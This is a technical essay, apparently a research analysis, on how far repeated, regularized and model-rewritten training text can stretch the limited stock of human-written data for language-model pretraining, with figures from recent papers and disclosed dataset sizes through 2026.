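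Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. With 200 million tokens of web text and ordinary weight decay, the best loss they reached was 3.75. Making the model larger stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this setting the loss kept falling as the models grew, and the trend pointed to 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

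The ordinary method would need 2.29 times as much text to match that projected loss. Without any projection, the regularized model with 1.4 billion parameters matched what the ordinary method achieves with 2.09 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Averaging the models' predictions helps because each model learns somewhat different features of the data and makes somewhat different mistakes. Using an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as having 3.75 times as much text. They projected that infinitely many infinitely large models would raise this to 5.17 times.

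Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a developer can transfer most of its advantage to one small model. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text written by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, about 18 times as much data, averaged 39.2%. Part of the ensemble's advantage came from better training settings. Updating the model after fewer examples was enough by itself to raise the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without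 this change.

Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced P, their measure of overfitting, by about 70%. It also made the first epoch less effective, so it was worth using only when compute was plentiful relative to data. With 250 million distinct tokens, strong weight decay began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 with the standard setting to 20.3.

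### Diffusion models and the replies

The strongest claims for repetition concern diffusion language models. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens in a passage from the visible tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens change in every epoch, so the model rarely gets the same prediction task twice and has less opportunity to memorize the answers.

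In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. They fitted the 2023 repetition formula to the results and got an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50. Training autoregressive models on each passage in 16 different word orders nearly closed the gap, which supports the idea that varied prediction tasks explain the advantage.

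Ni and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each type on 10 billion tokens of code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests. But they estimated that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute to reach their full potential, and found that these models also overfit eventually.

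An R* of 500 would raise the maximum value of repeated data to 501 times that of the distinct data alone. At the forecast's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, this would delay full use of the data by almost six years.

However, the autoregressive models in these comparisons used ordinary weight decay and overfit badly. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. They also tried dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network at each step. The table shows average scores on six language tests.

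| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, dropout of 10% | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues also hid random tokens from an autoregressive model while it still predicted the next token. This gave almost all of the benefit of diffusion.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of model with both ordinary and strong weight decay. These are the losses of models with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens:

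| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column doesn't show that either kind of model is better. Most of the advantage reported for diffusion seems to have come from comparing it with autoregressive models that weren't trained as well as they could have been. Ni and colleagues tried dropout and hidden tokens on autoregressive models and still found diffusion ahead, but they didn't try strong weight decay.

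### Varying the exercises

Developers can also vary the training task each time an autoregressive model sees the same text. Xu and colleagues gave a model two versions of each passage, one complete and one with random tokens hidden, and trained it to predict the next token in both. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters that already used strong weight decay, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, though it needs more computation at every step.

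They report that it also raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. Guessing would get 50%, so this is weak evidence that the model understood more.

Chen and colleagues tested several such changes, known as data augmentation, on their 150-million-parameter model. The table shows the lowest loss the model reached with each change, and when.

| Change to the training data | Lowest loss | Epoch |
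|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| All three, with only 5% of tokens replaced | 3.805 | 68 |

The changes could also interfere with one another. When the model had to predict further ahead from a passage in which 15% of the tokens were wrong, its loss fell only to 3.995, hardly better than with no changes. Corrupting a few tokens made the data harder to memorize, but corrupting too many left the model without the context it needed.

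All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.033. Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size, though they trained it on more text. Chen and colleagues show that augmentation delays overfitting in a weakly regularized model, but stronger weight decay might have been a simpler way to get much of the same improvement.

Some augmentation is counterproductive at the four or five epochs that matter for the forecast. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into tokens differently on each pass. This clearly lowered the loss after 16 epochs but slightly raised it after four.

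### From small experiments to frontier training

Most methods that promise more than the four-epoch result have been tested only on tiny datasets.

| Method | Largest model | Distinct tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.1-fold |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | Five of 1.4 billion | 0.2 billion | 3.8-fold |
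| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 3-fold, against a weak comparison |
| Hidden tokens as well as strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 0.2 to 0.4 billion | 1.3-fold |

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the gains looked roughly constant. But 1.6 billion is about 60,000 times less than the 100 trillion distinct tokens in the forecast. Even the largest run by Muennighoff and colleagues used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than the largest recent training runs.

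Projections from such small experiments already disagree. Like Videau and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law's two penalties interact, so a shortage of text costs a large model more than a small one. They proposed a law they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^p + B/U^(p/(1 + a)))^(a/p)

The constant p sets how abruptly the loss goes from being limited by model size to being limited by data. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.025 for the Chinchilla form. Yet its fitted value of E, the loss with unlimited parameters and text, is 0.31, while the laws fitted by Kim and colleagues give about 1.9. A law that predicts losses well over a small range can therefore be very wrong about E.

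The four-epoch result is more likely to hold. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends mainly on R·N/U, the number of repeats multiplied by parameters per distinct token. For four epochs at the Chinchilla ratio, that product is 0.6 at any model size, and they predict an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 per token. The 8.7-billion-parameter run in the 2023 paper had only about a third as much extra loss, so it may be smaller in larger models.

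The training run forecast for 2028, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, would need 408 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or about four passes over the distinct text. The first developers to use all the distinct text would therefore still be in the range where repetition does little harm.

The stronger methods need far more compute relative to data. The largest model in the weight-decay experiments had seven parameters for every distinct token and trained for eight epochs. The same proportions with 100 trillion distinct tokens would mean 700 trillion parameters:

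C = 6 × 700 trillion × 800 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^30 FLOP

That is about 70 times the compute of the 2028 run. Strong weight decay would begin to help earlier. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, doubling the distinct data multiplied the compute at which it began to help by about three or four. If that threshold grows with the square of the data, it would be 4 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP for 100 trillion tokens, ten times the compute of the 2028 run. With compute growing fourfold a year, training runs would reach it more than a year and a half after the 2028 run. A milder increase in weight decay might help sooner.

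The benefit from diffusion models looks even more remote. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones, and it gives about 5 × 10^32 FLOP for 100 trillion distinct tokens. This may be too high, since the diffusion model trained on 10 billion tokens of code overtook its autoregressive counterpart with about 70 times less compute than the formula gives for that much data. But those two models were compared on coding tests, while the formula predicts loss, and the autoregressive models were weakly regularized in both cases.

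### The effective stock recomputed

For ordinary training, the best-supported figure is that about four or five epochs make the data worth roughly 3.3 times as much. The direct measurements at four epochs gave 2.8 to 3.4, and the 2023 formula gives 3.7. With the raw stock and the share of text kept in the forecast:

effective stock = 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.3 ≈ 340 trillion tokens

Multipliers of 2.8 to 3.7 give 290 to 380 trillion tokens, so newer research on repetition barely changes the forecast of 300 trillion. The table shows how other assumptions would change the date when the data is fully used if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year.

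| Assumption about reuse | Effective stock | Date of full use |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch only | 100 trillion | 15 months earlier |
| Four or five epochs | 340 trillion | 2 months later |
| Strong weight decay as well, 2.1-fold | 700 trillion | 12 months later |
| Weight decay and an ensemble, 3.8-fold | 1,260 trillion | 20 months later |
| Upper limit of the 2023 formula | 1,630 trillion | 23 months later |

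The rows with weight decay rest on the untested assumption that the small-scale gains hold at larger scales and multiply the ordinary value of repetition. They also leave out the extra compute. Even ordinary repetition takes extra compute, because a model has to process 400 to 500 trillion tokens to get the value of 340 trillion.

Overtrained models, which see more tokens per parameter, need more text but also tolerate more repetition. At the ratio Meta used for Llama 3 70B, 11 times Chinchilla's, Chai and Xiong's rule gives nearly ten epochs before repeated tokens fall to half value. The effective stock would then be about 550 trillion tokens. Overtraining by that much brings the date of full use forward by 1.4 years if the stock stays the same, but the extra repetition would delay it by about seven months.

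## Whether generated text can replace human text

When repeating human text stops helping, developers can use a model to write more text, known as synthetic data. Its value depends on how they make it and how much human text they train on alongside it.

### Where generated text gets its information

The most common way to generate training text at large scale is rewriting. A developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, so the facts come from the page. Training on both versions exposes a model to each fact in different words, which makes memorizing one sentence less useful than learning what it means.

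A model can also write a textbook chapter or a story from scratch, given only a topic. All the information then comes from the model's own training data. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, argues that this method is limited because it needs large models, which are expensive and idiosyncratic.

To produce checked solutions, a developer gives a model a problem and collects many attempts. A program runs the code or verifies the proof, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass. The check adds information that the model doesn't reliably provide about which attempts are right.

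Information theory limits the first two methods. Let W be facts about the world, S all the human text behind the generated text (the pages being rewritten and everything the generator trained on), and Y the generated text. I(W; Y) is the amount of information that Y gives about W, and it cannot exceed what S gives:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; S)

Rewriting text cannot reveal an event that nobody has described. But as with screenshots and page code, real models fail to learn much of what a text contains, and a clearer or more varied version can help them learn more of it.

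### How models collapse

The main objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models reflect the original data less and less accurately. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces this mainly to repeated sampling.

Suppose that a collection has 100 documents, of which 60 are about football, 39 about cooking and one about beekeeping. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, choosing each topic at random. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is

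0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If none of the new documents cover beekeeping, a second model trained only on them never learns about it, and neither do its successors. If beekeeping survives the first round, it can still disappear in the next. The shares of common topics drift too. The chance that two randomly chosen documents have different topics falls by an average of 1% per generation, and eventually only one topic is left.

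A larger collection slows the drift but does little to preserve the rarest material. In a collection of M documents, a topic that appears once has a (1 − 1/M)^M chance of disappearing in the first round. That chance is about 37% whether the collection has a hundred documents or a hundred billion.

Real models also have errors that this example leaves out, which come from limited capacity and imperfect training. Shumailov and colleagues tested the whole process on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Training on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then gave the model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and it generated a continuation for each, producing a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

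Later models still learned part of the task, but they predicted real articles less well than the first model. Most of their output became more predictable, while some of it consisted of errors the first model would almost never have made. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

Generating the text with beam search probably made the collapse faster, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

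### Keeping the human text

Developers don't normally delete their old data when they generate more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding to the old data with replacing it. They trained a series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss rose, and by the eighth generation a 125-million-parameter model was producing words like "possibilitant". When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

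GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The result supports keeping the original data, whether it is human or synthetic.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. The first model learns from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the second model, and so on. If e is the first model's error, the error of the nth model is:

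replacing: e × n

adding: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulates, the nth batch is 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

The table applies this to the tenth model. The last row assumes many more examples than inputs to the model.

| Data for the tenth model | Error relative to the first model |
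|---|---|
| One generated batch | 10 |
| A generated dataset ten times as large | 2.9 |
| One real batch and nine generated ones | 1.55 |
| Ten real batches | About 0.1 |

Keeping the real data stops the error from growing without limit, but the tenth model's error is still 55% higher than the first's. Adding nine more batches of real data instead would have cut the error by about 90%. In this setting, generated data is harmless at best and cannot replace real data, because it contains only the earlier models' estimates plus noise.

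Adding data also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Later papers disagree about how far the reply holds, partly because they define collapse differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when generated data completely replaces real data, but argues that it is no longer unavoidable if even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible if the first concerns errors that grow without limit and the second errors that stop falling as more data is added.

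*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh real data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much synthetic data can also make the final model worse than one trained only on real data, as in the regression example.

Hugging Face replies that nobody trains models in a closed loop on their own output. Developers mix in human text, give the generator varied source material and choose where to use the results. This is a good answer for data that developers generate deliberately, but the theory applies more directly to AI-written pages that crawlers collect without distinguishing them from human text.

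### Rewriting the web

*Rephrasing the Web* introduced an early version of the method, in which a model paraphrased web pages in styles such as "like Wikipedia". Training on the originals and the paraphrases together made pretraining on C4 about three times as fast.

Nvidia used models to rewrite text on a much larger scale, producing 1.9 trillion tokens, about 30% of its Nemotron-CC dataset. The dataset's comparison with DCLM doesn't isolate the benefit of these tokens. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large open model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, including rephrased text for general knowledge and mathematics. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, rephrasing worked better than repeating the original text for several epochs.

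Training results depend on the share of rephrased text in the data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. The best mixtures of natural web text and rephrased text were about 30% rephrased, and Hugging Face reports that these mixtures sped up training 5- to 10-fold. Rephrased text alone did worse than natural text.

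In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested how much rewriting helps when human text is scarce. They gave each model only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. A one-billion-parameter model rewrote that text as paraphrases and in new formats, such as questions with answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward this rewriter for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model in training could still learn from. Whenever the model in training stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated another batch.

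The table shows average scores on nine tests. The last column is for models trained only on distinct human text, with as many tokens as the rewriting runs used.

| Model size | Human tokens available | Repetition | Rewriting | Unlimited human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

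Yu and Xiong also calculated how much distinct human text would give the same score in a single epoch. By that measure, rewriting was worth 5.2 times as much as repetition for the smallest model, 3.7 times for the middle one and 3.4 times for the largest.

Training the rewriter accounted for much of the gain. Without reinforcement learning, the same two kinds of rewriting were worth only 2.1 times as much as repetition for the smallest model, and rewriting with a prompt from Nemotron-CC was worth 2.3 times as much as repetition. The untrained rewriter often made things up, and only 35% of its reformatted texts were faithful to the source, compared with 96% after training.

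Some of the remaining gain may come from outside the small corpus. The rewriter had already been pretrained on other text, and larger models helped to evaluate its output. Yu and Xiong also used FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, to help choose useful rewrites, and this may favour tests in question form. On a test of common-sense questions, the 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites scored 45.9%, against 40.6% for the one with unlimited human text. But it scored lower on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, with 49.2% against 52.6%. New human text may therefore still be better for general prediction than the averages suggest.

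Rewriting made the data worth about 43 times as much as the distinct text alone for the smallest model, 26 times for the middle one and 18 times for the largest. If the multiplier of 18 held for the 100 trillion distinct tokens in the forecast, they would be worth about 1,850 trillion tokens, and full use would come a little under two years later than with four or five epochs. That is a guess from an experiment with 25,000 times less text, and the multiplier was still falling as the models grew.

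### How much to rewrite

Rewriting costs compute that a developer could spend on training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included this cost in a scaling law. If a share R of the D training tokens are rewrites, and the rewriter has M parameters, the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4MRD

The rewriter uses about two FLOP per parameter to read each source token and two more to write each new one. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, rewriting all the text adds two thirds to the training compute.

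Roberts and colleagues kept the two Chinchilla penalties in their law but let the irreducible loss E depend on R. They also added a penalty for repeating human text, like the one Lovelace and colleagues proposed. They fitted their law in two settings, one with plenty of human text and one with very little.

In a test where text was plentiful, researchers mixed educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu with rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The share rises partly because the rewriter stays the same size, so in larger runs it uses little compute compared with training.

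They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the predicted share. Its loss, in bits per byte, averaged 0.983 over 16 sources, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on human text and 0.972 for SmolLM2. The new model predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the training compute, so a rewriter's ability does not set an upper limit on the models that learn from it.

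However, most of the improvement was on material that educational web pages lack. On one source of program code, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average gain. On ordinary web text from C4, the loss was 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code, and some of that knowledge carried over into its rewrites.

The experiment with little text is better evidence that rewriting can stretch a fixed supply. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens and used them to train each rewriter from scratch, at the same size as the final model. The only outside data was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model, used to teach the rewriters to follow instructions.

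Models trained on human text alone overfitted after more than three epochs. Adding rewrites of that text gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. The models that produced the rewrites contained little information that wasn't in the original text, so most of the gain must have come from learning that text more thoroughly.

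The starting text matters as well. When Roberts and colleagues used DCLM in place of FineWeb-Edu, rewriting still helped, but by less.

### Estimates of the compute saved

No general figure exists for how much compute synthetic data saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that a company can match a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute by training on that model's output, though probably not ten times less.

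The evidence that generated text can replace human text is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its developers made other improvements too, so the essay treats this as an upper bound on the saving from generated text. In a narrow subject, a small amount of generated text can train a model well. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. The gap was much larger on a test of graduate-level science, where the smaller model scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

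These savings don't account for the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* raises the question of whether to count a larger model's training compute when it generates data for a smaller one. The savings also help the leading company less than those catching up, because it has no stronger model to copy.

Another Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that better data, including synthetic data, may explain much of the fall in the compute needed for a given ability. The author's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, but the essay doesn't separate the contribution of synthetic data from that of other data. Patel and Han also credit data for most progress in pretraining, but they did not test whether synthetic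 data can enlarge a corpus.

### Checked solutions in mathematics and code

Selecting good answers is difficult when most attempts are wrong. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are correct, and that a checker accepts every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. The correct share of the solutions it keeps is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

For a hard problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, this gives:

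| Wrong attempts accepted | Correct share of the kept solutions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| None | 100% |

Checking generated data works best in mathematics and code, where a checker can reject nearly all wrong answers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it almost never accepts a wrong one. A good set of tests can let few incorrect programs through. For an essay on the causes of a war, a developer has to rely on people or another model to judge. Even a judge that accepts only one bad answer in twenty would let many mistakes into the dataset on hard questions, because most generated answers to those questions are wrong.

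A reliable check also lets a model learn from its own output. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training on that one solution can make it succeed more often, and then it can attempt harder problems. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) applies the same idea to model collapse, using checks to remove errors that the next generation of models would otherwise learn.

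Keeping only the generated solutions that pass a check yields nothing when the model never succeeds. It also favours easy problems. With a hundred attempts at each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gives about 90 solutions and one that it solves 1% of the time gives about one, so developers have to limit how many solutions they use from the easy problems. A check also covers only what someone has specified. A program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs or be hard to maintain, and a proof can pass a proof checker even if the theorem was not worth proving.

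Generating more mathematical text without checking it brings diminishing returns. Roberts and colleagues cite a study in which a 123-billion-parameter model generated mathematical text from web pages. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the benefit of training on this text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

For code, generation turns a shortage of data partly into a cost in compute. By the earlier estimate, a model trained only on code with 10^26 FLOP would need 50 trillion tokens, about 45 trillion more than The Stack v3 contains. Suppose that a model with 30 billion active parameters generates the rest and that one attempt in ten passes its tests:

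2 × 30 billion × 45 trillion / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Generating the text can take about a quarter as much compute as the training run, not counting the compute needed to run the tests. If only one attempt in a hundred passes, generation takes nearly three times as much compute as training.

So public human-written code can run out before text does, as the earlier estimate suggests, while the supply of code for training keeps growing. How useful the extra code is compared with human-written code depends on how varied its problems are. Short exercises with clear tests are easy to generate in bulk, but large systems that many people have changed over many years are not. Repositories remain the main record of how programmers build and repair those systems.

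### What still depends on human text

Rewriting requires existing text, and the best mixtures for general web text keep much of the original. In the largest run by Roberts and colleagues, a model trained only on rewrites predicted web text less well than one trained on 32% rewrites. Even Yu and Xiong's carefully trained rewriter produced text that was somewhat more predictable than its sources, so some of the unusual material was still lost.

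Models also depend on people for anything that nobody has yet written down, such as recent events, the results of new experiments and the habits of a place that few outsiders visit. A program that can check the calculations in a scientific paper still can't check whether the researchers measured what they say they did. In law, history and most everyday subjects, people still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

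If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year after developers had used all the human text, generated text would have to make up 58% of the training data after one year and 97% after four. Shares that high may work for mathematics and code. For general text, the best-performing share in the experiments with scarce data was at most 71%, reached with a 3-billion-parameter model and 5 billion tokens of human text.

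## How the projections have fared by December 2026

"Running out" of data can mean that a single training run needs the whole effective stock of human text, that more human text stops making models better, or that a lack of data slows the progress of AI. These need not happen together. Most of the published dates are for the first, called full use, which depends on how much text developers now train on.

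### The largest disclosed datasets

If the largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the growth rate in that year's forecast implies nearly 60 trillion for 2026:

10 trillion × 2.4² ≈ 58 trillion

Developers have disclosed lower figures. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 the same month. In 2026, DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* on 33 trillion tokens, and Microsoft trained the model in *MAI-Thinking-1* on 30 trillion. A university team in Abu Dhabi built a 22-trillion-token corpus for *K2-Horizon* (2026). Two South Korean models used fewer tokens, 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026) and 8.2 trillion in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

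| Model | Tokens seen in pretraining | Upper limit on distinct human-written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | Under 40 trillion (includes images and video) |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | Under 36 trillion (includes synthetic text) |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | Under 15.5 trillion (includes rephrased text) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 33 trillion |
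| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 30 trillion | 30 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, four of six models (2026) | 22 trillion | About 12 trillion |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) | 20.7 trillion | 20.7 trillion |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | Under 12.5 trillion (includes synthetic text) |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion | Under 8.2 trillion (includes synthetic text) |

The last column gives only upper limits because the totals count every token used in training, including repeats. The A.X K2 developers, for example, upsampled some sources, so the model was trained on them more often than their size alone would justify.

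Totals also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Motif's tokenizer can put several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers Motif's developers tried, so small differences between rows mean little.

Microsoft's figure is the most useful for judging the supply of human text, because its team used no model-written text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data. The sources were web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, some of it under licence. If no token was repeated, pretraining used about 30% of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable. Mid-training, a later stage that concentrates on science, mathematics and code, used a further 3.55 trillion tokens.

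Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens are about five months behind the 2024 forecast's trend for 2026, which starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If the trend starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion instead, it implies 86 trillion for 2026, and the lag is more than ten months. Meta's training data grew faster than forecast from 2024 to 2025, but none of the 2026 models in the table used more than 40 trillion tokens. From April 2024 to December 2026, the largest disclosed dataset grew only about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the effective stock of 340 trillion tokens in late 2032, at the very end of the forecast's 80% interval. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, it would get there in mid-2029.

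### What the leading companies may have used

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish token counts for their recent models, and the models in the table are much smaller than the largest that companies now train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest recent runs. The amount of text needed for a run of that size depends on r, the number of training tokens per active parameter. The table uses D = √(rC/6), where D is the number of training tokens and C is the compute in FLOP.

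| Tokens per active parameter (r) | Where the ratio comes from | Tokens at 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 41 trillion |
| 100 to 200 | Microsoft's range for compute-optimal training | 91 to 129 trillion |
| 865 | MAI-Thinking-1 as trained | 268 trillion |
| 2,000 | 100-fold overtraining | 408 trillion |

The figure in the last row exceeds the effective stock, so a leading company could already have reached full use without disclosing it. Patel and Han describe frontier models as up to 100 times overtrained and compare their training sets to a cargo of "hundreds of trillions of tokens". They mention both figures in passing, without a source, and companies usually overtrain their smaller models most heavily. The calculation also assumes all the compute went into pretraining. But even the figures in the middle rows are well above the 58 trillion tokens the forecast implies,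 so the disclosed datasets are weak evidence that demand has fallen behind the forecast.

### Whether more human text still helps

The Chinchilla formula suggests that more text would still improve models, with diminishing returns. Ten times as much text cuts the data penalty, the part of a model's loss due to limited training data, by about half. Going from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to the equivalent of 340 trillion would lower the penalty from 0.067 to 0.035.

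Recent models offer some indirect evidence. *MAI-Thinking-1* reports results competitive with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, on a wide range of tests. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to these scores, but the model was pretrained only on human text and was not trained on another model's answers. So in 2026 a developer could still build a strong model without synthetic pretraining data.

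The K2-Horizon team had far more synthetic text available, about 10 trillion tokens. They chose their mixture by predicting how models trained on different mixtures would score at full scale, and the one with the best predicted score was heavy in web text. If web text had stopped helping, this procedure should have favoured the alternatives. But neither project isolates the effect of adding human text, and a clean test at this scale would require a full training run for each amount of text compared.

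### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies rarely publish pretraining results, but in November 2026 Pachocki posted the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, fell from 2.7 to 2.2. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 because code is more predictable than prose.

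Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses for 13 models. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A scaling law would normally predict the opposite. If the avoidable loss shrinks by the same proportion each time compute doubles, and compute doubles at regular intervals, the loss should fall by less each year.

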